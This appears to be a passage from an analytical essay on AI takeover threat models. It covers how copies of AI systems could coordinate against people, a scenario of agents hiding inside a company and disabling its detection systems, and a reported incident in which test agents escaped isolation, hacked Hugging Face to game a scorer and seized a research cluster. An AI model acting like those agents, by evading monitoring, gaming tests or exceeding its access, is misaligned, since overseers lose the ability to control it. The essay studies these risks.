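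Researchers would have to repeat these tests at several stages of reward training, because a model that looks like a selected character after a few weeks may not look like one after much more training. The strongest systems are the most likely to have had the extra training.

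## When an able character becomes dangerous

How capable a character would need to be to take power depends on its method. A single planner that outwits everybody needs far more ability than each member of a large, fast organisation of ordinary planners. A character that plans no better than people might also be better than anyone at another skill that brings power, such as persuasion.

### What the argument requires

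*Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, made "decisive strategic advantage" a standard term in this debate. Bostrom imagines an AI with "cognitive superpowers". According to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, such an AI could break into software across the world, manipulate people, make a fortune and develop new weapons. It could also devise better plans than people could imagine, and avoid any takeover attempt that they might detect and stop. This version of the argument depends on a planner far above the human level.

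Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets less demanding conditions. He is concerned with AI systems that have the three properties in this table.

| Property | What the system must do | Must it exceed people? |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | Outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as research, strategy, engineering or persuasion | Yes, at some of these tasks |
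| Agentic planning | Make and carry out plans to reach objectives, using models of the world | No |
| Strategic awareness | Plan with a reasonably accurate idea of what gaining and keeping power would achieve | No |

A character that planned like a competent manager and knew that money and allies are useful would already have the second and third properties. If it also wrote software better than anyone, it would have the first. One system would not have to take over alone, either. Carlsmith asks whether the power AI systems take could add up to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, and he emphasizes a single actor dominating the world less than some writers do.

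In Carlsmith's argument, systems with these properties cause an existential catastrophe only if they also seek power that nobody meant them to have and people fail to stop them. In 2021 he put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to over 10%.

### The argument from numbers

Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity even if none of them were more capable than a skilled person. He sets aside why they might want to, and asks only whether they could win if they worked together.

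His argument relies on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computers that trained it could then run copies for a total of 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

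A smaller number of copies could still do a lot of work, because copies don't sleep and may think faster than people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects developers to be able to run millions of copies of a powerful model at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If a person works 2,000 hours a year and a copy runs for all 8,760, a copy that thinks at human speed does the work of 4.4 people, and one that thinks ten times as fast does the work of 44.

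| Copies | Speed compared with a person | Equivalent number of full-time workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 | 5,300 |
| 1,200 | 10 | 53,000 |
| 1 million | 1 | 4.4 million |
| 1 million | 10 | 44 million |

These figures hold only if the copies always have something useful to do. Amodei notes that the physical world, or the software the copies use, may respond too slowly for them. If a project takes people 100 days, 20 of which they spend waiting for replies and deliveries, copies that think ten times as fast would need 28 days (20 + 80/10). Copies that think a hundred times as fast would still need almost 21. A political campaign or a weapons programme probably involves much more waiting than that.

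### Why a million copies are not a million advisers

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so adding copies improves their collective judgment little, just as a majority vote gains little from extra voters whose errors are correlated. If the correlation between the copies' errors is 0.5, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical), a million copies judge no better than two independent judges. They could still search a million documents, but if one copy has misjudged how a government will react, most of the others probably have too.

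Giving the copies different characters might lead them to make different mistakes, but it could also give them different aims. A doctor and a villain simulated by the same predictor have no reason to want the same thing. Reward training that produces a single assistant character makes shared aims more likely, and perhaps shared mistakes too.

Coordination also takes effort. A group of 1,200 agents has 719,400 possible pairs, so they can't all consult each other, and somebody has to assign the work. Carlsmith observes that human organisations outdo individuals especially at tasks whose parts people can do at the same time. Searching software for weaknesses is easy to divide this way, but choosing a strategy is hard to divide because each decision depends on the others.

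Having many copies also makes secrecy harder. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a plan away, the chance that at least one of a million copies does so is about 63%. With 300 million copies, we should expect about 300 leaks. Karnofsky imagines AIs that mostly behave well while they wait for an opportunity to act together, and one visible mistake can ruin a long plan like that.

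The most obvious objection is that people own the computers and could switch them off. Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder, but replies that AIs might recruit or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or use a company's own servers while appearing to do their assigned work. Once they had somewhere safe to operate, they could build up money and weapons. His reply is plausible for AIs that already run much of the economy, but less so for the first few thousand copies, which would have to find that safe place before anyone noticed.

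Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI, so their systems would hold each other in check. Karnofsky answers that this wouldn't help if the AIs worked together against people. Much of the argument depends on that assumption, and until recently there was little evidence about whether separate agents would cooperate without being told to.

### The attack on Hugging Face

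In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many found each other, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

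Most of the agents on the board had tasks that seemed impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's early belief that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. METR later found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, because they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating.

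Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, with no evidence of tampering with the public models. The agents gained nothing in the test, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around. They could have submitted the answers they already had.

The case supports part of the argument from numbers. METR judged that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached the group's milestones alone. Some experiments required agents to risk failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and many agreed. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. So separate agents with different tasks can cooperate on a large scale even when nobody has told them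 to.

The evidence also supports the objections. Hundreds of agents acted on the same false belief about the scorer, and talking to each other didn't correct it. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board during its active periods, but agents still duplicated work and ignored each other's requests to pause. METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

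The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could stop them, but only if it knew there was a reason to. On July 12 a large share of the agents' runs ended at once, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified, and the attack soon died down. METR doesn't know why the runs ended. OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity until July 19, by which time other agents had gained control of one of its research clusters. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise what that meant.

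None of this shows planning above the human level. Schneier quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13, an average of one every 22 seconds. A team of twenty people working around the clock would match that pace if each person acted about once every seven minutes. Hugging Face's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* describes the attack as "thousands of small, automated decisions, executed at machine speed".

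The individual steps could be impressive. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, calls the attack very sophisticated. But expert human hackers also carry out sophisticated attacks, and no human team attempted this one for comparison. The overall strategy was poor because it took enormous effort to solve a problem that didn't exist.

METR's account has gaps. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and covered little outside the week that ended on July 13. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, gives a more alarming personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover.

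Cotra describes a takeover that starts inside an AI company. Agents would first set up a hidden operation on its computers and disable the systems meant to detect them. They would then bring newer, more capable models into the operation as the company developed them. By the end, they would control the company, and governments would depend on its AI. She thinks frontier agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months.

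Her percentage is an impression rather than a measurement. It reflects how many agents took part, how well they cooperated and how ambitious they were, not how well they planned. Her scenario still matters here because the first agents wouldn't need to plan better than people, but they would need to stay hidden until the company built something more capable. The agents in July made little effort to hide from people, so the incident provides little evidence about whether they could.

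### Persuasion

Carlsmith lists persuasion among the abilities that bring power, and it may be one of the first in which AI clearly exceeds people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations.

In the first study, people in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically took 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated. They repeated the procedure with debaters they had coached as the human persuaders and, in another experiment, with professional canvassers.

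| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, had paid time for research and could win up to £1,000. In these political conversations, which did not include the canvassers, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI's average. By Cunningham's strong standard, which requires beating the best single person, the AI was superhuman at this task.

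In the last experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments consistent with this, including one in which factual detail mattered more than the size of the model or tailoring the message to the person.

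An AI can be superhuman at persuasion even if none of its arguments is better than a good debater's. Its claims don't all have to be true, either. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were poor at noticing which were false. Making more claims is an advantage within a single conversation, and holding many conversations at once multiplies it. One person working full time would need about 117 years to hold 14-minute conversations with a million people, while a model with enough computers could hold them all in the same afternoon.

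It would still need a million people willing to talk, and the study's participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. Among participants the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A two-point shift in opinion might decide a close election, but it wouldn't persuade a general to hand over an army. Plans to take power usually depend on winning over a few well-placed people who have reasons to be suspicious, which this study didn't test.

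### When each view expects danger

If a character can't exceed its sources, a model trained only on human text will never produce a superhuman planner, however large it becomes. The danger from superhuman planning would begin when developers train models with rewards for carrying out long plans, or on text from AI systems that already plan better than people. Developers would therefore have some control over when the danger begins. But they already use reward training heavily, so this view is reassuring only about base models.

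The Hugging Face case is another reason to watch that stage of training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment, and to exchange data with other agents without permission, became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. Reward training may therefore make a model more able and more likely to ignore limits at about the same time.

The date when a character becomes dangerous is much harder to predict if a model must become more capable than people in order to predict them. The model could then have superhuman planning ability that goes unused until a prompt or a small amount of further training draws it out, as retraining one layer of the chess model Maia-2 drew out good moves. Someone might discover how to do this months after the model's release, and if the developer had published the network, nobody could recall it. Testing only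 the characters would give no warning. There is still little evidence that models have unused planning ability above the level of their data, but before releasing a model, developers could look for it by training a copy to use whatever ability it has.

Pooling suggests a slower and more uneven change. Models would first surpass people at tasks where it helps to know many fields, avoid careless mistakes or produce facts quickly, such as persuasion. They would surpass people at original strategy later. *The Problem*, an essay that warns about superintelligence, also predicts that weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills.

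On this view, an AI could meet Carlsmith's condition of advanced capability early and still fail to take power, because a plan can fail at its weakest point. If a plan needs five abilities, and a character has a 99% chance of success with each of the first four but only 20% with the fifth, the plan works about 19% of the time. But people might supply the fifth ability if the character could pay or persuade them.

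A slow change would also give the defenders time. In a comment on *The Problem*, one reader argues that if AIs about as good as people exist for several years before far more capable ones, the later systems will arrive in a very different world. People could use the earlier AIs to find security flaws and monitor newer models. This would help only if the earlier AIs didn't cooperate with the newer ones, and the agents in July readily helped each other.

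If a character is as capable as the author the model infers, a request beyond the elicitation frontier can create danger by leading the model to predict a hostile AI. A model could therefore be safe for months and then become dangerous when somebody asks it for a plan that no human team could devise, even though its developer has changed nothing.

AI-written text in the training data would bring that point closer, and its content would matter as well as its amount. Future training data will probably include reports about the Hugging Face attack, with quotations from agents as they decided to join it. A model trained on those reports might predict similar behaviour when continuing the log of an AI agent stuck on an impossible task. The same prompt could then be riskier with a later model than with an equally capable earlier one.
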